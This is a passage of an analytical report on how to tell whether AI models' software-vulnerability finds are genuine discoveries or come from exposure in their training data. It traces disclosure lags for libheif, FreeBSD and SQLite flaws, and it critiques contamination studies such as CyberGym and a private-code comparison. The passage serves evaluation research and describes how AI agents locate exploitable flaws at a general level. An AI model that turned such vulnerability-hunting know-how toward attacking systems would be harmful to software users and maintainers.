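Cornelißen (2026) checked the story against the published advisories in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* and gives a different history. He identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-32882, dates its record to 19 May 2026, and says version 1.22.0 fixed it.

Hacktron's version fits the other evidence better. libheif had released version 1.21.0 by 29 December 2025, so a change from 2025 should have reached users in that version or one soon after it, well before 1.22.0. Debian's *CVE-2026-32882* describes a crash or a possible leak of memory contents, which is milder than the flaw Hacktron used. Intruder also reproduces a 20 September social-media post about an update to a scanning tool. The post lists CVE-2026-32882 and two other numbered libheif flaws, and separately mentions the exploit attempts that have no CVE. This evidence isn't conclusive, but on either account the repair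 was public before the model looked at the package, by about two months on Cornelißen's dates and more than six on Hacktron's.

If Hacktron is right, an evaluator has no disclosure date to compare with a cutoff. If someone assigned the flaw an identifier in November 2026, it would pass the check for Claude Opus 5, whose stated cutoff is May 2026. But the repaired code had been public since 2025, at least ten months before that disclosure.

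The case also shows that the lack of a CVE record for a flaw in live software doesn't mean that nobody knew of it. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that repairs were missing from the package, so it either compared the package with newer libheif code or already knew something about the repairs. Hacktron's account doesn't make clear which.

### How long the lag lasts

The lag varies widely between flaws. It was at least 193 days for the Astropy flaw but seems to have been much shorter for one in libheif. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates between finders and software vendors, notified libheif of CVE-2025-65586 on 15 December 2025. Snoke, who wrote the centre's note on the flaw, identifies version 1.21.0 as the fixed version, which was out by 29 December. CERT/CC last updated its libheif entry on 20 January 2026. If it first published the note that day, the fix had already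 been public for at least 22 days.

These cases are too few to give a typical lag, and they are easy to find partly because somebody recorded the dates. Debian's tracker page for libheif covers more flaws, but only in one project. Some time after 18 September 2026, it listed 67 flaws that still affected at least one Debian version. Of these, 28 had a CVE identifier, and the other 39 (58%) had only a temporary Debian name and a GitHub advisory number.

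The tracker gives a title for 23 of those 39 entries, and some titles include the type of flaw, the function where it occurs and the kind of input that triggers it. The other 16 have an advisory number and no description. Debian's development branch already contained a fixed version for all 16, so a reader could have compared the old code with the new before the tracker had any description of the flaw.

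If these flaws get CVE records later, an evaluator who relies on the records will date all 39 from when those records appear. But 58% is probably much higher than usual, because libheif had an exceptional number of reports in 2026 and a list of unresolved flaws over-represents recent ones, whose records may not have been published yet.

### Documents that only some people can read

Some early writing about flaws reaches the open web late or never. Security companies send bulletins to paying customers, and Linux distributors receive advance warnings on private mailing lists under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set date. Web crawlers cannot read these bulletins or lists. Conference organisers, however, often post abstracts publicly weeks before a talk. Anyone can then learn that a speaker will present a flaw in a particular product, but the abstract rarely gives the flaw's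 location in the code.

Bug-bounty reports, which researchers submit to a company for a possible reward, usually start out private. Hacktron reported its findings to OpenAI on 25 July 2026 and also sent a report to Discourse. Cornelißen dates Discourse's public advisory to 28 July and Hacktron's full account to 18 September. In the 55 days between the report to OpenAI and the full account, the companies could read details that the public could not, although the underlying libheif fix had been public all along.

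The group of early readers can be large when a flaw affects many products. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage process that OpenAI proposed after two months of work on flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners first confirm the flaw and build a repair. Affected organisations then get time to prepare before the wider release. A distributor might adapt the repair to an older release, and a security vendor might write filters that block malicious traffic. Governments learn of the flaw next, followed by a wider group of distributors and operators. Everyone else learns of it when the patch ships.

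Depending on their role, some of these early readers get only the signs of an attack to look for in their network logs, while others get a working exploit. OpenAI warned that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", and the plan calls for a new timeline if a public patch reveals the flaw. The security firm Calif had also separately found one of the PHP flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another security company, Wiz, had found both on its own.

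The cutoff-date check can usually leave out private documents, because a developer that trains on public web pages won't have them. The PHP case is an exception because OpenAI took part in the response, and its process includes asking frontier models to look for ways around a proposed patch. The model's developer may therefore have detailed material about a flaw weeks before the first public trace. Zorz reports nothing about OpenAI training on such material, but public dates can't rule it out, just as they can't rule out training on users' private coding sessions.

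Private documents matter more when someone claims to have found a flaw unknown to the maintainers. A confidential report disproves that claim if the maintainers received it first, even if no crawler could access it.

### One flaw from advisory to notice

The choice of date matters for CVE-2026-47247, a libheif flaw that could let an attacker recover fragments of a server's memory from images the server had converted. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-47247*, a researcher using the name rel-s reported it, and a libheif maintainer published an advisory on 19 May 2026. Wiz labels its page as AI-generated, so the date needs some support, and Cornelißen gives the same date for the record of another flaw fixed in version 1.22.0. On 20 May, Cybersecurity Help's bulletin *SB2026052069* (2026) covered 22 libheif flaws, and its first entry already gave the function, the type of flaw and the kind of malformed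 file that triggers it.

GitHub had probably reserved CVE-2026-47247 by then. It reserved CVE-2026-45788 on 13 May, and the bulletin of 20 May used CVE-2026-47709. If GitHub assigns numbers in roughly rising order, it reserved CVE-2026-47247 in the same week.

The CVE record was published on 4 July, 46 days after the advisory, according to *CVE-2026-47247* (2026), a page from the software distributor BellSoft. On 22 July, Rathi opened a tracking bug, *CVE-2026-47247 libheif* (2026), for Fedora, another version of Linux. Debian's notice of 8 August, 81 days after the advisory, also covers the flaw.

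OSV's *DEBIAN-CVE-2026-41071* (2026) gives an earlier publication date, 22 May, for another flaw that version 1.22.0 repaired. For a model with a stated cutoff of 31 May, the check would reject that flaw and accept CVE-2026-47247, although the same release repaired both.

If training data ended exactly at the stated cutoff, the check would wrongly class CVE-2026-47247 as unseen for any cutoff from 19 May to 3 July. If the developer kept collecting data after the stated cutoff, the check would make the same error for every model with a cutoff before 4 July and a last training date of 19 May or later. Two of the three models with dates in the earlier table meet both conditions.

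| Model | Stated cutoff | Latest training data | Days from cutoff to CVE record | When training data end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 December 2025 | February 2026 | 215 | At least 80 days before the advisory |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 2026 | 34 to 64 | 43 to 73 days after the advisory |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 6 August 2026 | 65 | 79 days after the advisory |

The flaw passes the usual check for all three models. For GPT-5.5 the result is probably right, since only a fix commit or other trace from February or earlier could make it wrong. For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the developers were still collecting data when the advisory was public. Using the advisory's date instead of the record's would only partly help, because the advisory came 19 days after Astra's stated cutoff and the flaw would still pass for that model.

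An evaluator who knows Astra's last training date can still wrongly conclude that the flaw was new to the model if they date it by a distributor's notice. Debian published its notice on 8 August, two days after OpenAI's last reported collection date, but OpenAI had been able to collect the advisory for 79 days.

### How much a trace gives away

Both developers may have missed the advisory. A crawler fetches only part of the web, and a busy project has thousands of pages for individual commits. OpenAI's crawl for Astra ended in May, so it may have stopped before 19 May or missed the page in the remaining days of the month. Collections of source code may also store each file as it was on one day, without its history. A copy made after the repair would contain the correct function but no sign that it had ever been wrong.

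How much a model could learn also depends on the type of trace. A bare advisory number in Debian's tracker would not help it find a flaw. A changelog line that mentions invalid values would help a little if it named the function, while an OSS-Fuzz report with a crashing input could reveal nearly everything about the flaw. A fix commit is between these extremes because it shows the exact place the model has to find in a test, but the model would have to connect the change with a security problem in the older code.

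Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a model with no exposure would find 30 of 100 flaws. Suppose also that every flaw had an unlabelled fix commit before training ended, that the developer collected 40% of those commits, and that a collected commit gives the model a 10% chance of finding a flaw it would otherwise miss. The expected number found is

30 + 70 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 32.8

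so exposure adds fewer than three flaws. Now suppose that the traces are full advisories with technical write-ups, that the developer collected 90% of them, and that each gives a 50% chance of finding a flaw the model would otherwise miss. The expected number becomes

30 + 70 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 61.5

and the model owes about half of its successes to exposure.

The real percentages are unknown, and measuring them requires testing what models recall. With the first set of numbers, an evaluator who wants only an approximate success rate could tolerate the error. The error would matter more to someone who presents a single find as proof of discovery, because about one success in twelve would still depend on exposure, and the dates alone could not show which ones.

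## Older code, copied code and related flaws

Training data can help a model find a flaw even if the data contains no report of that flaw. The data may include the vulnerable code, a fix for another copy of that code, an earlier incomplete fix, or a description of a similar mistake in a different program. Comparing the flaw's disclosure date with the model's training cutoff does not show whether the data included any of these.

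### The vulnerable code itself

Flaws often sit in software for years before anyone notices them. Anthropic writes that many of the flaws its Claude Mythos Preview model found were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD's code is public, so Anthropic could easily have trained the model on the flawed lines before anyone knew they were wrong.

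Flawed lines on their own do not count as a public trace, because they come with no indication that anything is wrong. In a source-code test, the evaluator gives the model those lines anyway. Earlier training can add familiarity with the rest of the program, such as what a function is for and how other parts of the code call it. This helps most when the program is too large to read during the test. Google Project Zero (2024) saw an example with Big Sleep, a vulnerability-finding agent built with Google DeepMind. When writing test inputs for the SQLite database engine, the agent often chose a suitable built-in feature without looking up what was available. The team remarked that the agent seemed to know far more about SQLite than they did.

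The model still has to notice the mistake and show that an attacker can reach it. Familiarity with the code might even make the mistake harder to notice, since a model learns to predict the code it trains on and could come to treat a common mistake as normal. Dozono, Engesser and colleagues suggest in *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* that familiarity may instead help a model detect a flaw whose CVE record it never saw.

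### Copied code

Programmers copy code between projects, and sometimes fork a whole project, so that a second team develops its own copy separately. A fix to one copy does not reach the others unless somebody applies it to them too.

One of the best-known finds attributed to Mythos Preview seems to be a flaw of this kind. FreeBSD (2026), the project behind another operating system, published an advisory for CVE-2026-4747 on 26 March 2026. The flawed code, which handles credentials in network requests, copied data into a fixed amount of memory without checking that the data would fit. On 4 September 2007, the MIT Kerberos Team's *MIT krb5 Security Advisory 2007-006* (2007) announced a repair for the same kind of mistake in Kerberos, a system for proving identity over a network. An article by Rival Security, quoted in a post on the Nexa mailing list, describes the two repairs as nearly identical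 and concludes that the discovery was "already within its training data".

A model trained on the 2007 advisory and patch could have learned which function was at fault, which check was missing and how to add it. It would still have had to recognise the same code under different names in FreeBSD, confirm that FreeBSD had never added the check, and establish that an attacker could send data long enough to trigger the flaw. These steps take work, but much less than finding the mistake with no precedent.

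Rival Security's conclusion goes further than the evidence. The Kerberos fix had been public for more than 18 years and was very probably in the training data, but it was not publicly known that FreeBSD still had the flaw. The similarity of the two fixes also does not show that the model used the earlier one, because the fix for a missing length check is obvious.

flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a polemical blog post, reports that a company called AISLE later tried eight open-weight models on the flaw and that all eight detected it. One was OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI released that model in August 2025, so its weights cannot contain FreeBSD's advisory but may well contain something about the Kerberos one. The flaw may therefore have been familiar to the models, or it may simply have been easy to see. If AISLE showed them only the relevant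 function, their task was also far easier than searching an operating system.

### Incomplete fixes

A patch can leave part of a flaw in place. The MIT Kerberos Team updated the Kerberos advisory the day after publishing it because the first patch still let 32 bytes of data overflow the available space. Engineers at the University of Michigan and Sun had found the error.

The remaining error has its own identifier, CVE-2007-4743, so in the catalogue it looks like a separate flaw with a later disclosure date, even though MIT's original advisory had already revealed the function, the type of mistake and most of the fix. A model trained on that advisory would only have had to check whether the fix covered every case. That check can be difficult, as the people who wrote and reviewed MIT's first patch got it wrong.

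For *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. In the main task, an agent gets the code and a description of a flaw and must produce an input that triggers it. The work also led to the discovery of 34 zero-days and 18 incomplete patches. They count the two groups separately, which is sensible because an agent that breaks a patch after being given a description of the original flaw has had a great deal of help.

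### Variants and Big Sleep

A variant repeats the pattern of an earlier flaw elsewhere in the same program or in related software. In variant analysis, a researcher starts from a known flaw or a recent code change and looks for related mistakes that nobody has repaired. Trail of Bits' *Stranger Strings* (2022) describes an exploitable flaw in SQLite that the security company's researchers found this way and published that October. They had read a blog post about a flaw in which PHP converted the length of a piece of text to a number type too small to hold it, and they thought the mistake was ideal for variant analysis.

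A model that had trained on the PHP post would have known what sort of conversion to look for, but it would still have had to find one in SQLite and work out whether a length could get large enough to cause harm.

In Google Project Zero's 2024 experiment, the Big Sleep team collected recent commits to SQLite and removed trivial ones. For each remaining commit, they put the message and the changed lines in the agent's instructions as a precedent and asked it to look through the current code for related problems that might still be there. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro and could run SQLite in a debugger.

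The successful run began with a commit that made a large change to how SQLite plans certain searches. The agent suspected a mistake in the functions the commit had changed, and tried to adapt the commit's test. The test failed because it needed a missing extension, so the agent switched to another feature of SQLite. This led it to a function that mishandled a special value of −1 in a field that normally holds a column number. The agent described the problem vaguely until the program crashed, then explained the cause clearly. The team reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the flaw had appeared in an official release.

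Google Project Zero says that the flaw was only "loosely related" to the starting commit, as often happens in human variant analysis. The agent got a part of the program to examine and a theory to test from the commit, but the flaw was elsewhere. The team also used 150 hours of processor time on fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs, and did not find the flaw. Even so, they thought at the time that a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as their agent.

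Google has said less about where Big Sleep's later searches started. Walker (2025), in *A summer of security*, announced that the agent had found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, with the help of Google's threat intelligence team. Walker describes the flaw as known only to attackers, so it was new to the maintainers but not to everyone. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, Google refused to share any details of the discovery. The agent may have received a general warning about SQLite or a close description of the flaw, and finding the flaw would be much harder with only the warning. The next month, Google announced that Big Sleep had found its first 20 flaws, in programs such as FFmpeg and ImageMagick (Dataconomy, 2025). Google withheld the details until the maintainers had fixed the flaws.

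Google's *Stronger with every update* (July 2026) reports that Big Sleep found flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code in 2025. Google now runs Big Sleep and a second tool, CodeMender, every 24 hours on all changes to the browser's code. In May 2026 this process stopped more than 20 flaws from reaching users.

A different Gemini agent found a flaw that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. Google then improved that agent by giving it all of Chrome's previous CVE records and the full history of Chrome's code. SecurityWeek writes that the agent "was trained on" this material, but Google describes it as a way to take the models beyond their training data. An agent with these records can look up precedents regardless of its model's training cutoff.

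### Whether a variant counts as a discovery

Security researchers have long treated variants as real finds. Trail of Bits took its idea from someone else's work on PHP, but the SQLite flaw was still new to SQLite's developers. The Big Sleep team chose variant analysis partly because attackers keep exploiting variants of flaws that vendors have already patched. On this view, a model that finds a variant has done ordinary expert work and deserves the same credit as a person would.

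The opposing view is that such a find does not show that a model can discover flaws without a close precedent. The Big Sleep team's reasoning gives this view good support. They thought variant analysis suited the models of 2024 better than open-ended research because a starting point removes much of the ambiguity. If precedents make the task easier, a model's success rate on flaws with precedents will overstate its rate on flaws without them.

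The two sides are mostly defending different claims. Anthropic claims that the software's developers did not know about the zero-days Mythos Preview found, which can be true of a copied flaw or a variant no matter how many precedents it has. Precedents also matter little to the question of whether a model would be useful to a defender or dangerous in an attacker's hands, provided that the software in question contains similar flaws. They matter a great deal to a claim that the model worked out the mistake from the code alone. A variant is also almost no evidence that the model can find flaws unlike any on record.

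Some invented numbers show what happens when an evaluator mixes these claims up. Suppose that 70 of the 100 flaws in a test have a close precedent and 30 do not, and that a model finds 42 of the 70 and 3 of the 30. Its overall score is 45%. In a program where only a fifth of the flaws have a close precedent, the expected rate would be

0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.20

so the test score would be more than twice as high as the rate in that program. The 45% is still a fair estimate for software with the same mix of flaws as the test.

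An evaluator who wants to separate the two groups also has to decide how similar an earlier flaw must be to count as a close precedent. The Kerberos flaw was nearly the same as FreeBSD's, while the PHP flaw shared only a type of mistake with the one in SQLite. If sharing a type of mistake, such as a missing length check, were enough, most human discoveries would have close precedents too.

### When the flaw entered the code

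The date on which a flaw entered the code, E, gives a firmer guarantee than the disclosure date. If E is later than L, the last training date, the model cannot have trained on the flawed version of the program or on a report of the flaw in that program, because the flaw did not exist yet. An evaluator who can show that E is later than L need not search for silent fixes or old changelogs.

Big Sleep's 2024 find probably comes close to meeting this condition. Dozono and colleagues list a November 2023 cutoff for Gemini 1.5 Pro. SQLite normally has several releases a year, and no release contained the flaw by October 2024, so it very likely entered the code after that cutoff. Google may have trained the model on later material, which leaves some doubt.

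Even if a flaw entered the software after a model's training cutoff, copied code or variants could have helped the model find it. A daily.dev summary of Anthropic's April 2026 post says the FreeBSD flaw was 17 years old, so it entered FreeBSD in 2008 or 2009, after MIT had repaired Kerberos. If a hypothetical model's training ended in December 2007, it ended before the flaw entered FreeBSD, but the model could still have trained on the Kerberos advisory.

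The date a flaw entered the code is often hard to establish. CVE records usually give a range of affected versions, and sources can differ on where it starts. CERT/CC, citing MIT's advisory, says that the 2007 flaw did not affect Kerberos versions before 1.5, but the description in the CVE record starts at 1.4. Some records identify the commit that introduced a flaw, as Debian's tracker does for one of the libheif flaws. Dozono and colleagues had no such information for either of their two collections of flaws, so they could take a version of each program that contained the flaw but could not tell how long it had been there.

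A project's history can also mislead, because it may show when someone last edited or moved a line but not when the mistake first appeared. The history of copied code may begin only on the day someone copied it from another project. Some flaws also have more than one plausible entry date. Chrome's developers describe code that is safe until a small, unrelated change elsewhere makes it vulnerable. A model's training data could include the older code but not the change that made it vulnerable. For such a flaw, E has to be the date of the later change, since the program was not vulnerable before it.

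## Comparing scores on older, newer and private vulnerabilities

An evaluator who cannot determine when every trace of each flaw first appeared can check a model's scores for signs that its training data included information about the flaws. Evaluators usually split a set of known flaws at the model's stated training cutoff and compare its success rates on the older and newer flaws. If the model relies on information about the flaws in its training data, it should do worse on the newer ones, because less of the writing about them could have been included. Other researchers compare flaws in public code with flaws in private code that crawlers cannot read.

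These comparisons describe groups of flaws, so even a large drop in score cannot show whether a model had seen a particular flaw. They also assume that the groups would be equally hard for a model that had seen none of the flaws, which is difficult to check.

### CyberGym's date split

CyberGym's 1,507 known flaws come from OSS-Fuzz and were disclosed between January 2017 and April 2025. To make each task, Wang and colleagues found the commit that fixed the flaw and had GPT-4.1 turn its message into a short description of the flaw. The agent gets this description, the code and a working copy of the program, and can take up to 100 steps. An attempt succeeds if the agent's input crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one.

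Wang and colleagues compared the two sides of the cutoff for the four models that had more than 50 newer flaws.

| Model | Success before cutoff | Success after cutoff | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) | 0.86 |
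| o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) | 0.77 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true success rates were the same. Three models did slightly better on the newer flaws. Only GPT-4.1 did worse, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about one time in eight.

Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination had a limited impact, but the groups of newer flaws are too small to support this with much confidence. For GPT-4.1, a 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts puts the change in score from older to newer flaws between a rise of about 1 point and a fall of about 7. A 7-point fall would remove most of the model's score. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the interval runs from a rise of about 9 points to a fall of about 5.

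The low scores limit how much memory can have helped. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the older flaws, so memory cannot have added more than 9.7 points. This limit becomes useless as models improve, since memory could account for far more than 9.7 points of an 80% score. Wang and colleagues also argue that success takes complex reasoning that is not publicly available for training. This argument is less convincing, because OSS-Fuzz reports include a crashing input, which is what the agent has to produce.

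The main task is also a poor test of how exposure affects discovery, because its description comes from the fix commit's message and gives every agent much of what an exposed model might have remembered. A harder version of the task leaves the description out. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws in that version and the same share of the newer ones (5 of 142). With only five successes, however, the true rate on newer flaws could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 8%.

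Wang and colleagues checked whether the newer flaws were easier or harder by comparing the lengths of the known crashing inputs, since agents do much worse when these are long. The lengths were very similar on both sides of the cutoffs, which is reassuring, though length is only one part of difficulty. For GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, splitting the flaws by date also nearly splits them by source. An existing archive that stops at the end of July 2024 supplied 1,368 of the flaws, and Wang and colleagues collected the other 139 themselves. Almost all of the 142 newer flaws are therefore probably among those 139.

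All four models date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. Nobody can repeat the comparison on CyberGym with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, because their stated cutoffs all fall after April 2025, which leaves no vulnerabilities for the newer group. Wang and colleagues also published the tasks online, so later models' training data may include them.

### How exposure on both sides hides the effect

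A comparison can also fail because late training data or early public traces gave the model exposure to some of the newer flaws too.

Let e be the share of older flaws with exposure and m the share of newer ones. Let s be the model's success rate on flaws with exposure and u its rate on flaws without it. If the two groups are equally hard, then

score on older flaws = e × s + (1 − e) × u = u + e(s − u)

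score on newer flaws = m × s + (1 − m) × u = u + m(s − u)

gap = (e − m)(s − u)

Exposure added e(s − u) to the older score and m(s − u) to the newer one, so the gap understates the effect of exposure on the older score by m(s − u).

Suppose a model's training data included 80% of the older flaws and 50% of the newer ones, and the model succeeds on 30% of the flaws it was trained on and 10% of the rest. It would score 26% on the older flaws and 20% on the newer ones. The 6-point gap understates the effect of exposure, which added 16 points to the older score and 10 to the newer one. An evaluator who treated the 20% as free of contamination would report twice the model's real discovery rate of 10%.

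A gap of this size is also hard to detect. The usual standard is a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which gives the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84. The number of flaws needed in each group is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.26 × 0.74 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.06² ≈ 770

If the model had no exposure to any of the newer flaws, it would score 10% on them, the gap would be 16 points, and the evaluator would need about 87 flaws per group. Hidden exposure makes the required number almost nine times as large.

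CyberGym has too few newer flaws to reliably detect a difference of six percentage points. If GPT-4.1's true rates had been 26% on older flaws and 20% on newer ones, a test with 1,365 older flaws and 142 newer ones would have detected the difference only about 40% of the time. Adding older flaws would hardly help, because even with an unlimited supply of them, the test would still need about 350 newer ones.

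### Private code and the Teamscale study

Private code can bring m close to zero without relying on dates. Dozono and colleagues used Teamscale, a commercial program of more than 1.7 million lines that checks the quality of other software. Its maker, CQSE, does not publish the code or request CVE records for the security bugs it fixes. Two of the five researchers work at CQSE, and the team took 35 flaws from the company's records. For comparison, they used 100 flaws from CWE-Bench-Java, a public test set with one flaw from each of its open-source projects. They left out another 20 from that set for technical reasons, such as files too large for the models to read.

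For each flaw, the model received every file that the fix changed and had to name the methods (small units of code) that needed repair. Naming one correct method was enough. This is much easier than searching a whole program, but the task was the same for both sets.

Dozono and colleagues measured recall, the share of known flaws that the model found, and precision, roughly the share of its reports that were correct. They combined the two in a standard score:

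F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the F1 scores for both sets, and for the public set split by the year of the CVE record.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Private (35) | Public (100) | Public, before 2023 (81) | Public, 2023 onwards (19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
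| Gemini 1.5 Pro | November 2023 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Every model did worse on the private code. F1 was about 20 points lower on average, and precision averaged 34%, compared with 56% on the public code. The difference was statistically significant in precision for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, and in F1 for three of the five models.

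Dozono and colleagues call this strong evidence that contamination inflates scores, but accept that results from one private system may not generalise. The result is good evidence that scores on the public set overestimate how these models would do on Teamscale, but weaker evidence that contamination is the cause, because the two sets differ in other ways.

One difference between the public and private sets is their mix of flaws. Dozono and colleagues sorted the flaws into injection flaws, where a program treats an outsider's input as instructions, and access-control flaws, where it lets someone reach things they should not. Access-control flaws make up 46 of the 100 public flaws and 25 of the 35 private ones. The mix alone cannot explain the lower scores on the private set, because on the public set the models did better on access control than on injection. Giving the public set the same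 mix as the private one would raise its average recall from 0.67 to about 0.70, compared with 0.45 on the private set.

The definition of an access-control flaw could matter more. All 46 in the public set are path traversals, in which someone uses a specially written file name to reach files outside the permitted folder. This well-known mistake often leaves a recognisable pattern in the code. The private category could include many other mistakes, such as a missing permission check, which may be hard to spot without knowing what each user should be allowed to do. GPT-4o's results fit this explanation. Between the public and private sets, its F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.45 on access control but rose slightly on injection, from 0.63 to 0.67, although exposure to the public flaws should have helped with both types. However, there are only ten private injection flaws, and the other four models did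 worse on them than on the public ones.

Teamscale is also much larger than the average project in the public set, which has about 280,000 lines. The models saw only the files that the fix changed, so they would be at a disadvantage if Teamscale's flaws depended more on code in other files. One team wrote all of Teamscale in a fairly consistent style, so anything about the program that makes it hard for language models could affect all 35 flaws, which makes them much weaker evidence than flaws from 35 different private programs would be.

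Even if the sets were equally hard, the comparison would combine two effects, because the models may have trained on reports of the public flaws and may also know the public programs better. Anyone claiming that a model can discover new flaws needs to separate these effects. This isn't necessary when deciding whether to use a model on private code, where it would have neither advantage.

### Where the date split fell

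Dozono and colleagues also compared the models' scores on public flaws with CVE records from before 2023 and on those with records from 2023 onwards. All five models had a lower F1 on the newer flaws, by 13 points on average, but the researchers call the result inconclusive. The difference in F1 was statistically significant only for o3-mini, and the difference in recall only for o3-mini and GPT-4o. They ran 15 significance tests, so one or two significant results at the 5% level would not be surprising even if dates made no difference. There were only 19 newer flaws, so detecting or missing one changes recall by about five points.

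The split between older and newer flaws was also too early for the models' cutoffs, which run from October 2023 to October 2024. Only one of the 19 newer flaws has a record from 2024. Dozono and colleagues write that the fixes and reports for the newer group came out after the models' cutoffs, but at least 18 of the 19 records came out before the cutoffs of the two Claude models. If the 2023 records were spread evenly over the year, at least 13 would predate the earliest cutoff. So m may have been large for every model, in which case the formula gives a small gap however much exposure helps.

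This mistake makes the Claude models useful as a rough control. Nearly all the flaws on both sides of the split were public before the Claude models' cutoffs, yet F1 fell by 11 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 5 or 6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Perhaps the newer flaws were a little harder, or less had been written about them by the time training ended. F1 fell by 18 points for GPT-4o and 26 for o3-mini, which have the earliest cutoffs. We would expect these larger falls if the two models had missed some of the newer reports. But F1 fell by just 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose cutoff is only a month later, and with 19 flaws all of these differences could be due to chance.

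### Tests in which exposure should matter less

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the cutoff comparison to penetration testing, a broader task in which someone attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Yang and colleagues divided this work into stages and tested nine models on 346 tasks in 12 simulated web systems. They report no consistent advantage across the stages for tasks involving vulnerabilities from before the cutoff, and infer that exposure to these vulnerabilities in training had only a limited effect on the scores.

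This is weak evidence about discovery, because the models did not have to remember the vulnerabilities. The task supplied the details of a flaw in the stages that required them. In the stage where models gathered a list of possible weaknesses, they wrote search queries and a search service fetched the results, so information about newer flaws was also available. In the formula, this design makes s − u small, so the gap should be small whatever the model trained on.

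Two other results are more informative about flaws without a public record. At the gathering stage, the models found on average 45% of all the listed weaknesses but only 17% of those without a CVE identifier. Yang and colleagues think this is because information about uncatalogued weaknesses is scattered across blogs and forums and hard to search for. One system also contained a flaw with no public documentation, and every model missed it. Models that relied on public records would be expected to miss it, but this one flaw may just have been difficult.

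Exposure to a vulnerability in training might even lower a model's score on it. Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues reported in *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, a workshop paper from February 2026, that three small models did slightly better on newer vulnerabilities. The models read information about a known flaw, rather than searching code, and answered four questions that help an organisation decide how urgently to repair it, such as whether attackers were already using it. Their average F1 score was 0.393 on 192 flaws from before August 2023 and 0.437 on 192 flaws from after the start of November 2023. The researchers left out the three months in between, which was a sensible precaution because the models' stated cutoffs all fell around that period.

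Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that early, incomplete reports in the training data misled the models about the older flaws. If so, s would be lower than u, making the gap negative. This is plausible for a question such as whether attackers are using a flaw, since the answer changes over time. But the evidence is thin. The p-value was 0.075, and the calculation treated 144 average scores from each period as independent even though they came from the same 192 flaws. For a quarter of those averages, the correct answer was a risk level that the researchers had assigned and written into the instructions, so remembering the flaw should have made no difference.

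Their review of earlier work also shows that newer material does not always produce lower scores. Roberts and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on programming exercises published after their cutoffs. But Cao and colleagues found that some models did better at completing newer code, and thought this might be because language models had written much of the newer code.

### Reading a fall or a null result

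A fall in score from older to newer vulnerabilities is useful evidence of contamination if the two groups are equally hard and exposure helps. Under those conditions, the gap is at most e(s − u), the amount exposure added to the older score. A reliable fall of 6 points therefore means that exposure added at least 6 points to the older score, but the newer score may also be contaminated.

A null result, meaning no detectable difference, is weaker evidence that exposure didn't raise the scores than a gap is that it did. At best it limits the size of (e − m)(s − u), which can be small because exposure was equally common in both groups. If a model had seen half the flaws in each group, and succeeded on 30% of flaws with exposure and 10% without, it would score 20% on both groups, and exposure would account for half of that score.

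Changes in difficulty can mislead in either direction. If the newer flaws are easier by d points, with or without exposure, the gap becomes

(e − m)(s − u) − d

In the example with scores of 26% and 20%, the gap would disappear if the newer flaws were 6 points easier and double if they were 6 points harder.

Newer flaws may be harder or easier for models to find than older ones. People and fuzzers tend to find the easier flaws in a program first, which would leave harder ones for later years. But Dozono and colleagues suggest that newer code may suit the models better because programmers increasingly write it with AI assistants. Agents such as Google's Big Sleep also now find some of the flaws that maintainers disclose, so a test set built from recent disclosures will include flaws that some model has already found. Other models may find those flaws more easily than the ones in an older set,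 which could hide a drop in scores caused by the newer flaws being absent from the training data.

A null result is more informative if the evaluator can show that exposure would have made a difference. One version of CyberGym's task gives the agent the fix and details of the crash, and GPT-4.1 succeeded much more often with this help than with the description alone. To test the effect of exposure, an evaluator could add the fix to the version without a description and use the score as a rough estimate of s for a model that remembered the fix perfectly. If the fix barely raised the score, the date comparison would have had little chance of detecting contamination.

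The evaluator can also reduce m by choosing newer flaws whose first public trace came after the model's weights were archived. If m is zero and the two groups are equally hard, the gap measures all of e(s − u).

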